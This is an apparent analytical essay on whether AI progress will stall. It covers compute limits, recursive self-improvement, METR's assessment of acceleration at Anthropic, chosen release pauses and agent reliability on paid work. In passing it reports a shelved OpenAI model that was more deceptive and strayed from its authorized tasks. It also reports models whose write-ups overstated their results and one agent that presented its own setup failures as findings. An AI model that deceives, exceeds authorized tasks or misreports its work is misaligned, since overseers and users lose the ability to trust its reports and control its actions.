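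Those gains are modest on a scale of 21, but they are in the ability that had seemed to be missing. Epoch also finds that more capable models take better notes, which suggests that this kind of learning may improve along with models' other abilities.

This kind of learning is still limited. Generality Labs audited the benchmark in July and found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten but gave up in September because the extra practice made little difference. A person, by contrast, can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Epoch's experiment mostly involved models that weren't learning much to begin with, so it is weak evidence about Opus 5.5. A worker who kept every lesson in a notebook and reread it each morning could do many jobs reasonably well, but might not learn to tell a macrophage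 from a lookalike, because people often can't write that sort of skill down.

### Earlier walls and what followed

The claim that no fix is in sight is the weakest in the argument, partly because outsiders would struggle to see one coming. Companies keep their methods secret, and Marcus complained in September that little was known about how Astra works. The fixes so far have also been less dramatic than a new theory of intelligence. They include training models to reason at length, letting them keep that reasoning, and having them take notes. Ruthenis allowed that the breakthrough might be a slight tweak to existing models, but thought it was probably years away.

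People have predicted a wall several times before:

| Date | Who | Claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning, the method behind these models, is hitting a wall | ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 |
| November and December 2024 | Press reports, Sutskever | Pretraining is running out | Full o1 in December, then about 14 points a year on Epoch's index for reasoning models |
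| March 2025 | Ruthenis | No known avenue of progress leads to AGI, and AI won't innovate by itself | Original mathematical results in 2026 |
| August 2025 | Newport | Today's AI may be about as good as it will get for a while | Seven records on Epoch's index in ten months |

The table is a little unfair to some of them. Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that scale alone wouldn't produce reliable reasoning and that AI would also need to manipulate symbols. Models that write code and keep symbolic notes are arguably closer to what he asked for than to what he was criticizing. Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and may have been right. Ruthenis said nothing known would lead to AGI, and according to ARC Prize, nothing has yet.

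These claims also tend to appear during lulls, and a few months of releases are a poor guide to whether a method has run out. Bogaart and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o1 led Epoch's index for a little over three months, the longest lead since GPT-4's. Ruthenis wrote near the end of that period, and Newport wrote two weeks after GPT-5 had disappointed people. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, thought it had been reasonable in the summer of 2025 to believe that progress had stalled, but that METR's results had refuted the strongest version of this belief by the following March.

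Failed predictions of a stall count more against a confident critic than a cautious one. Suppose the confident critic puts the chance of a stall at 50 percent in any given year, the cautious critic puts it at 10 percent, and four years pass without one. The confident critic had given that outcome a probability of 0.5^4, or about 6 percent, and the cautious critic 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the confident critic only about a 9 percent chance of being right. But if the cautious critic is right, the chance of a stall within the next five years is still 41 percent.

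Even this overstates the record, because it treats each year as a separate test, and much of the progress since late 2024 came from one technique, reasoning. Developers have replaced a slowing method with a new one perhaps two or three times. That is encouraging, but it is a small sample from which to conclude that they always will.

Computer chips are a useful comparison. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Anyone who had expected speeds to keep rising because they always had would have been wrong. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead, so computers kept improving, but ordinary programs no longer got faster just by running on a new machine.

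## Whether resources and AI-run research can sustain the pace

AI companies have kept up their rate of improvement partly by using several times more computing power each year. No company can do this forever, and it could become too expensive even while it still works. Companies hope AI will partly make up for slower growth in computing power by doing the research that leads to the next model.

### Why steady progress needs ever more computing

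Under Kaplan's scaling law, returns to computing power diminish, so a developer that wants equal improvements at equal intervals has to multiply it by the same factor each time. Linear progress on Epoch's index therefore requires exponential growth in chips and electricity.

Better algorithms reduce the computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Together, these two trends make "effective computing" grow roughly tenfold a year.

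Suppose ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective computing, and algorithms keep improving at the GPT-2 rate. Progress would then slow as follows if companies could no longer quadruple their computing:

| Yearly growth in training computing | Yearly growth in effective computing | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 10 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 5 times | 70% |
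| 1.5 times | 3.8 times | 58% |
| None | 2.5 times | 40% |

Progress would continue even in the bottom row, where 40 percent of a 14-point annual trend leaves nearly 6 points a year. But 40 percent is probably too optimistic, because researchers need large computers to test new algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing. GPT-2 is also tiny by today's standards, so its factor of 700 may not apply to frontier models.

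Companies can also move computing from one use to another, but only for a while. A company that spends 1 percent of its computing on reinforcement learning can raise that tenfold without buying more chips. A second tenfold increase would use all its computing. For this reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* expected the recent growth in time horizons, about tenfold a year, to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. The November scores show no slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

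### Chips, electricity, data and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is still one of the most thorough public studies of the physical limits on AI scaling. It concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold each year until 2030, which would allow a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. The study came out just before reasoning models added to the demand for computing, so it may understate the competition among uses for the same chips.

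The world has enough electricity for data centers, but getting enough of it to one place is difficult. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The largest training runs may need several gigawatts, and a big nuclear reactor supplies about one. New power lines and power stations can take longer to build than the data centers that need them.

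Chip supply was still growing quickly in November 2026, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing power because prices change and each generation of chips is more powerful, but this growth makes it unlikely that a chip shortage will immediately halt AI progress.

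Text is scarcer, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. This shortage matters less than it would have in 2023, because reinforcement learning produces new data as the model attempts tasks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data.

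Money may be the hardest limit to judge, because it depends on what investors believe. Revenue has helped so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Some of this acceleration occurs because faster-growing companies make up a rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

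Companies are also borrowing heavily. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. A loss of confidence could reduce investment well before electricity runs short.

Even without a crash, this growth has to slow at some point. If an industry spent $1 trillion a year and doubled that amount every year, after seven years it would spend more than the whole world now produces annually. So the current method can probably support several more years of gains, but hardly several more decades at the same rate.

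### When improvement feeds on itself

AI could change this calculation by speeding up research. A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce a still better model that helps with the next round. People call this recursive self-improvement, but the term has several meanings. According to a July note by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill for METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself without human help.

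It is more useful to ask how strong the loop is. Define its strength as the size of the improvement that one round causes in the next, divided by the size of the round's own improvement, while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability:

| Round | Gain at strength 0.5 | Gain at strength 1 | Gain at strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
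| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 10 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 50.6 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 10 | 75.9 |
| Total after six rounds | 19.7 | 60 | 207.8 |

In the 0.5 column, the total never passes 20, however many rounds follow. At 1, progress continues at the same pace. At 1.5, each round adds more than the one before, and the total is over 1,100 after ten rounds. AI could be doing most of the research in all three cases.

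Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a similar threshold, using a "reproduction number" like the one for an infectious disease:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share that survives) / increase in difficulty

Suppose an improved model could make researchers 12 percent more productive, but half of that gain is lost while ideas wait for testing, and the next improvement is 8 percent harder to find. Dividing the remaining 6 percent gain by the 8 percent increase in difficulty gives 0.75, which is below 1, so the effect fades. If the company clears the backlog so that 80 percent of the gain remains, the ratio rises to 1.2 with the same model, and the effect grows. This can happen with human researchers still involved, as long as they don't delay the work.

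In Burtsev's model, extra money and staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that the number is above 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. Companies also learn from each other. If two companies each have a number of 0.7 alone, and each passes on gains of 0.4 to the other, their combined number is 1.1.

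The time each round takes matters as much as the size of its gain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite by a particular date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. With four-month rounds, the six rounds in the table take two years. If the first round took four months and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into eight months, and even with constant gains per round, the total would grow without limit. Nobody expects this to happen literally, because training runs and experiments take time, which would eventually limit the pace.

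### Two estimates of a loop that is too weak

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on what AI engineers report about their own work, the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents arrived. Over a 10-point gain, 15 percent compounds to about four times the productivity, while 9 percent compounds to only 2.4 times.

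They call this a rough calculation and say the 9 percent has been rising. They also list things that could hold the figure down later. AI may help with only parts of research, leaving people to judge which ideas are worth trying, and faster researchers may have to wait for the same computers. In the July note, Cunningham and Whitfill don't find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

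Naam (2026) is much more sceptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* In September, Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had used the same economic model and found a shortfall of less than a factor of two. I suspect the estimates differ mainly because Naam thinks AI helps less. Cunningham and colleagues start from engineers' reports, whereas Naam argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks and that OpenAI's own data show a weak loop.

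Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, with neither a plateau nor a sudden explosion. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Lambert (2026) had taken a similar position in March in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting a year or more of fast but not runaway progress.

Naam argued, among other things, that the data showed no sign of acceleration. Six weeks later, METR published evidence that at least one company had accelerated.

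### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models.

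Their main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. They compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
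| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fit the data about as well. The wider range therefore represents the uncertainty better. Not everyone on the team agreed on the overall figure of two, either.

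METR sees two possible explanations for the lower result with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the finding considerably. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes its later pace look better by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI, but judged that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The 80 percent figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Anthropic staff disagreed about the share, and one told METR that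 hiring was probably the biggest factor.

One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Bot Mutiny reports that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to work out the loop's strength. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic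 co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The redactions don't obviously favor Anthropic, which had been more cautious in public than METR. In a public report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research but hadn't yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, a confidential version gave a central estimate of just under double the pace and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

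METR's finding is decent evidence that Anthropic sped up on work with clear answers, and that AI had a good deal to do with it. It is much weaker evidence that the loop can sustain itself, because a loop far too weak to run away can still double the pace of progress. In the toy example, suppose new chips and human ideas add 10 points each round and the loop has a strength of 0.5. Each round's gain is then 10 points plus half the previous round's gain, so the pace climbs from 10 points a round towards 20 and levels off.

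### Google's steady line and a failed invention

In October, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of ability had risen steadily. The laboratory credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing and to investment in the organization.

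Google and Anthropic could both be right. They used different indexes, and Anthropic may have reorganized its research around AI sooner. But Google's result shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without improving its models much faster. That result may already be out of date. In late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International, though an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than October's data.

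Epoch AI tested AI's ability to do original research more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent one.

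This fits METR's account of AI that makes researchers faster but doesn't replace them. One invention is a small sample, though. Also, if a company's researchers have more ideas than they can test, the company can gain a lot from AI that produces no original ideas.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, draws a much stronger conclusion from it. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

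Cotra notes that progress comes from both computing and algorithms. METR had found no extra growth in computing, so algorithms must account for the whole increase in pace. If each had supplied half of the old pace, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing. With the same computers, doubling the rate of progress would then take four times the labor, and tripling it would take nine times.

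Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on a speed-up of something like tenfold today, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. If this acceleration keeps compounding, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the starting point. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, algorithms would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 3.2 times the labor. Giving AI credit for only 80 percent of a doubling lowers the ninefold figure to about 6.8.

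Cotra finds some support in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is sensible because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools are much better now, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging how much they help.

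Other attempts at the same conversion give roughly similar results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that speeding up labor fourfold would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Its best guess was that labor at the time was only about 1.55 times as fast as before. If METR is right, that guess was either far too low or soon out of date.

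The weakest part of the argument is its claim that progress will compound. Cotra infers from the growing difficulty of research that AI must be helping enormously. Naam cites the same difficulty as a reason to expect that better AI may be needed just to keep up the current pace. These can both be true, in which case progress will compound only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty does. One year of doubled progress isn't enough to show whether it will. If Anthropic's pace in late 2027 is still about twice the old one, the loop probably has a strength below 1. If the pace has reached four times the old one, Cotra's extrapolation will seem much more plausible.

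Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the evaluators could look for one.

### Pauses that people choose

People can also choose to slow progress. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a debate in San Francisco about whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow AI development before self-improvement gets out of control. By then, developers and governments had already delayed several releases.

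OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and beat GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, so OpenAI was still able to improve its models.

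The US government has caused delays too. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. A 30-day wait before each release would delay every model by a month, but it wouldn't reduce the number of improvements in a year.

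OpenAI's proposal of November 30 could have a much larger effect. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they would measure ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text. Such a limit might therefore hold back pretraining while agents kept improving.

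### Telling a pause from a plateau

From outside, a chosen pause and a technical plateau can look the same, because in both cases the record on Epoch's index stays flat. The differences show up elsewhere:

| What to look at | If companies are holding back releases | If the technology has reached a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | They go on improving | They have stopped improving too |
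| The next release | It jumps to roughly where the old trend would be | It barely beats the old record |
| Developers not covered by the restriction | They overtake the old record | They catch up with it and stop there |
| Larger training runs | They still produce clearly better models | They produce almost no gain |

Unreleased models are the best evidence of whether AI progress is keeping its pace. METR's assessment included Anthropic's internal models, and the results don't fit the view that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. With public models alone, one could argue for that view, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Few outsiders see data on internal models, so in most lulls people have to wait for the next release to tell whether progress has slowed.

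The size of the improvement in that release helps show whether the company paused only its releases or its research as well. On a trend of 14 points a year, a company that only delays its releases for six months should return with a model about 7 points better than its last. If it also stopped research, the next model might be hardly better than the last, and only the rate of improvement afterwards would distinguish the pause from a plateau.

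In the year after GPT-4, other developers improved quickly while the best performance stayed the same. They would have improved quickly whether or not the technology had reached its limit, so their progress is evidence about that limit only once they match the best performance.

Some pauses will be hard to classify as either a company's choice or a technical limit. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and it released a successor within two months. If a later, stronger model failed the same tests and nobody knew how to fix it, the company would still be choosing to wait, but because of a technical problem that more chips might not solve.

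## Agents as a way out of the chatbot form

Faster progress in the laboratories changes little for someone whose chatbot can only give advice, because that person still has to act on it. The breakout prediction depends on agents that also carry out the advice. Consumers can already subscribe to agents that shop, send email and fill in forms, and several research groups have tried agents on work that people are normally paid to do.

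### The working loop, step by step

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an errand for Dots, the company's personal agents. A customer buys a television, and a few weeks later it is on sale for $300 less. The agent notices, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the customer approves. An agent typically handles an errand like this in a loop:

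1. The software around the model sends it the goal, the user's instructions, a description of each available tool, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a short instruction that names a tool and how to use it, such as searching the user's email for the receipt.
3. The software checks that the agent has permission and runs the tool. Before a purchase or a refund request, it stops and asks the user.
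4. The software adds the result to the record, whether that is the receipt or an error message.
5. The model processes the longer record and writes its next instruction, which may correct the last one.
6. The loop ends when the model reports that the job is done, or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

Many websites and programs have no direct connection for other software, so the agent has to work through the screen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a set-up in which an agent takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot to see what changed. This is slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and scored 72.6 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken roughly 75 minutes per task and scored 65.7 percent.

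A conversation with a chatbot can also be a loop, but the person has to do what an agent's tools would do. Someone fixing a spreadsheet pastes in the formula the chatbot suggests, gets an error, copies the error back into the chat and tries again. If the repair takes 60 steps, the person has to act 60 times. With an agent, the same person might write one instruction, approve a change or two and check the result. They now need to be good at saying what they want and judging whether they got it.

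### Where a chatbot with tools becomes something else

"A chatbot with tools" is a fair description of how agents work, since the same model produces text in both cases and the software treats some of the text as instructions. By Willison's definition, even a chatbot that searches the web several times before it answers is an agent, but its user still has to act on the reply.

The products differ more in what they leave to the person:

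| Product | What the AI does outside the conversation | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Nothing | Everything except the thinking that the reply contains |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Reads a few pages | Everything after the reading |
| Research tool that works for half an hour | Reads many pages and writes a report | Checks the report and acts on it |
| Programming agent | Changes files and runs tests | Sets the goal and reviews the changes |
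| Personal agent with a standing assignment | Watches accounts and prepares purchases or requests | Approves some actions and catches mistakes |

The research tool is the hardest of these to classify, because whether a product has gone beyond the chatbot depends partly on the job. The tool has done a piece of work if it saves a lawyer's assistant two days of reading, even though it changed nothing outside the conversation. But a long report on hotels is still only advice to a user who wanted to book one.

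Standing assignments are the clearest break from the chatbot form, because users don't have to type a request each time. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of an agent that watches the user's internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal while the app is closed. Since OpenAI sells Dots inside ChatGPT, people can move beyond the chatbot form without switching apps.

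### Why 99 percent is not enough

A person can delegate a long job only if the agent gets nearly every step right. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 0% |
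| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If a chatbot's accuracy rose from 99 to 99.9 percent, its user would get nine fewer bad answers per thousand, which few people would notice. For someone delegating 100-step jobs, the same improvement at each step would raise the success rate from 37 to 90 percent. This is the best reason to think agents could go from nearly useless to very useful within a few releases.

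The calculation underestimates most agents, though, because they can notice a mistake and try again. A failed login produces an error message, and a broken program fails its tests. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of steps right, notices nine in ten of its mistakes, and can retry each of those once with the same 99 percent chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9 percent. It then finishes about 90 percent of 100-step jobs, nearly as many as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes but never retries.

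Retrying can't fix every kind of mistake. If an agent misunderstands what the user wants, each later step can look correct, and a second attempt will probably repeat the misunderstanding. Suppose this happens on one job in ten and the agent never notices. An agent that would otherwise succeed on 90 percent of jobs then succeeds on 81 percent, and retrying won't recover the lost jobs. Retrying also can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

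Center for AI Safety researchers found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so they added another agent as a critic. The critic opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares them with the client's brief, and the worker revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. This improved results, but an AI checker can have the same weaknesses as the AI it checks. When the researchers built an automated judge to replace their human evaluators, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the model in the right program to see this.

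### Whether agents have become more consistent

An agent that completes 60 percent of its tasks might always complete the same 60 percent, or it might have a 60 percent chance on every task. The first kind is much easier to use because people can learn which jobs to give it.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured this difference along with other parts of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with airline customers. Each agent tried every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident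 they were.

The score for consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Recent models did improve noticeably at matching their stated confidence to their success rates and at following rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation on τ-bench. On GAIA, however, their stated confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Many models also remained sensitive to wording, so an agent might handle "cancel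 my subscription" but fail on "end my plan".

The consistency measure can understate progress. An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. If a better model solves some of those tasks half the time, its consistency on them drops to nearly zero, even though it is more useful. Some of the flatness in consistency is therefore to be expected while models are learning to do new things. This may also help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

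Inconsistency still limits what people can delegate to agents. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times. A programmer can keep the attempt that worked, but when a company lets an agent answer customers, the failed attempts reach them too. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that a 90 percent success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough when a person reviews the work, but not when the agent acts alone.

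The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models the study tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. The study also used only one agent program for each benchmark, and a better program might have caught more mistakes. It is good evidence that reliability lagged behind ability until the middle of 2026, but weaker evidence about the agents on sale in December.

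### Agents on paid work

Epoch AI's staff have tested agents on their own jobs several times. Epoch AI reported that one of its researchers tried to hand over three tasks early in 2026. In one, an agent asked to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter transferred some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data it was given, but the style was off and some of the facts were wrong, and the researcher would have preferred to start again.

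Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended this to six models and tasks such as designing graphics and planning research in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a length limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

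Hong found that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra was at 65. Neither met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to check itself.

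An agent that scores 82 percent on a list of 20 requirements misses three or four, which somebody has to find and fix. Hong and colleagues argue that this helps explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores, since people can stop checking a task only once the agent nearly always gets all of it right. Epoch has reached that point with one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 made an acceptable chart on the first try so often that the team dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it.

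Freelance work is a harder test. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. The projects span fields including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

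When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8 percent, or about 38. Some of the rise probably comes from a better set-up, because the newer agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and the critic. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had much the same set-up, so the model itself clearly mattered. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

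Replacing freelancers with Fable 5 might not have saved money at its success rate. The average project was worth $600, and the researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each. If every attempt had cost $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, before paying anyone to pick out the good ones. Actual costs were lower because most attempts stayed below the limit, but a client would have needed a higher success rate or a way to tell in advance which projects suited the agent.

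The length of a project doesn't help with that choice. METR's time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index, agents' success did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

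Several companies that supply data and tests to AI developers have published their own results. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* covers office work in 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files and software. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists newer tests of engineering and programming. The programming tests measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's code. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* describes an automatically graded test built from projects that experts had already completed.

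| Test | Work | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Corporate law | 67.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 54.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Physical-Engineering's Last Exam | Mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering | 48.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Finished projects from many fields | 26% (best agent in an early round) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

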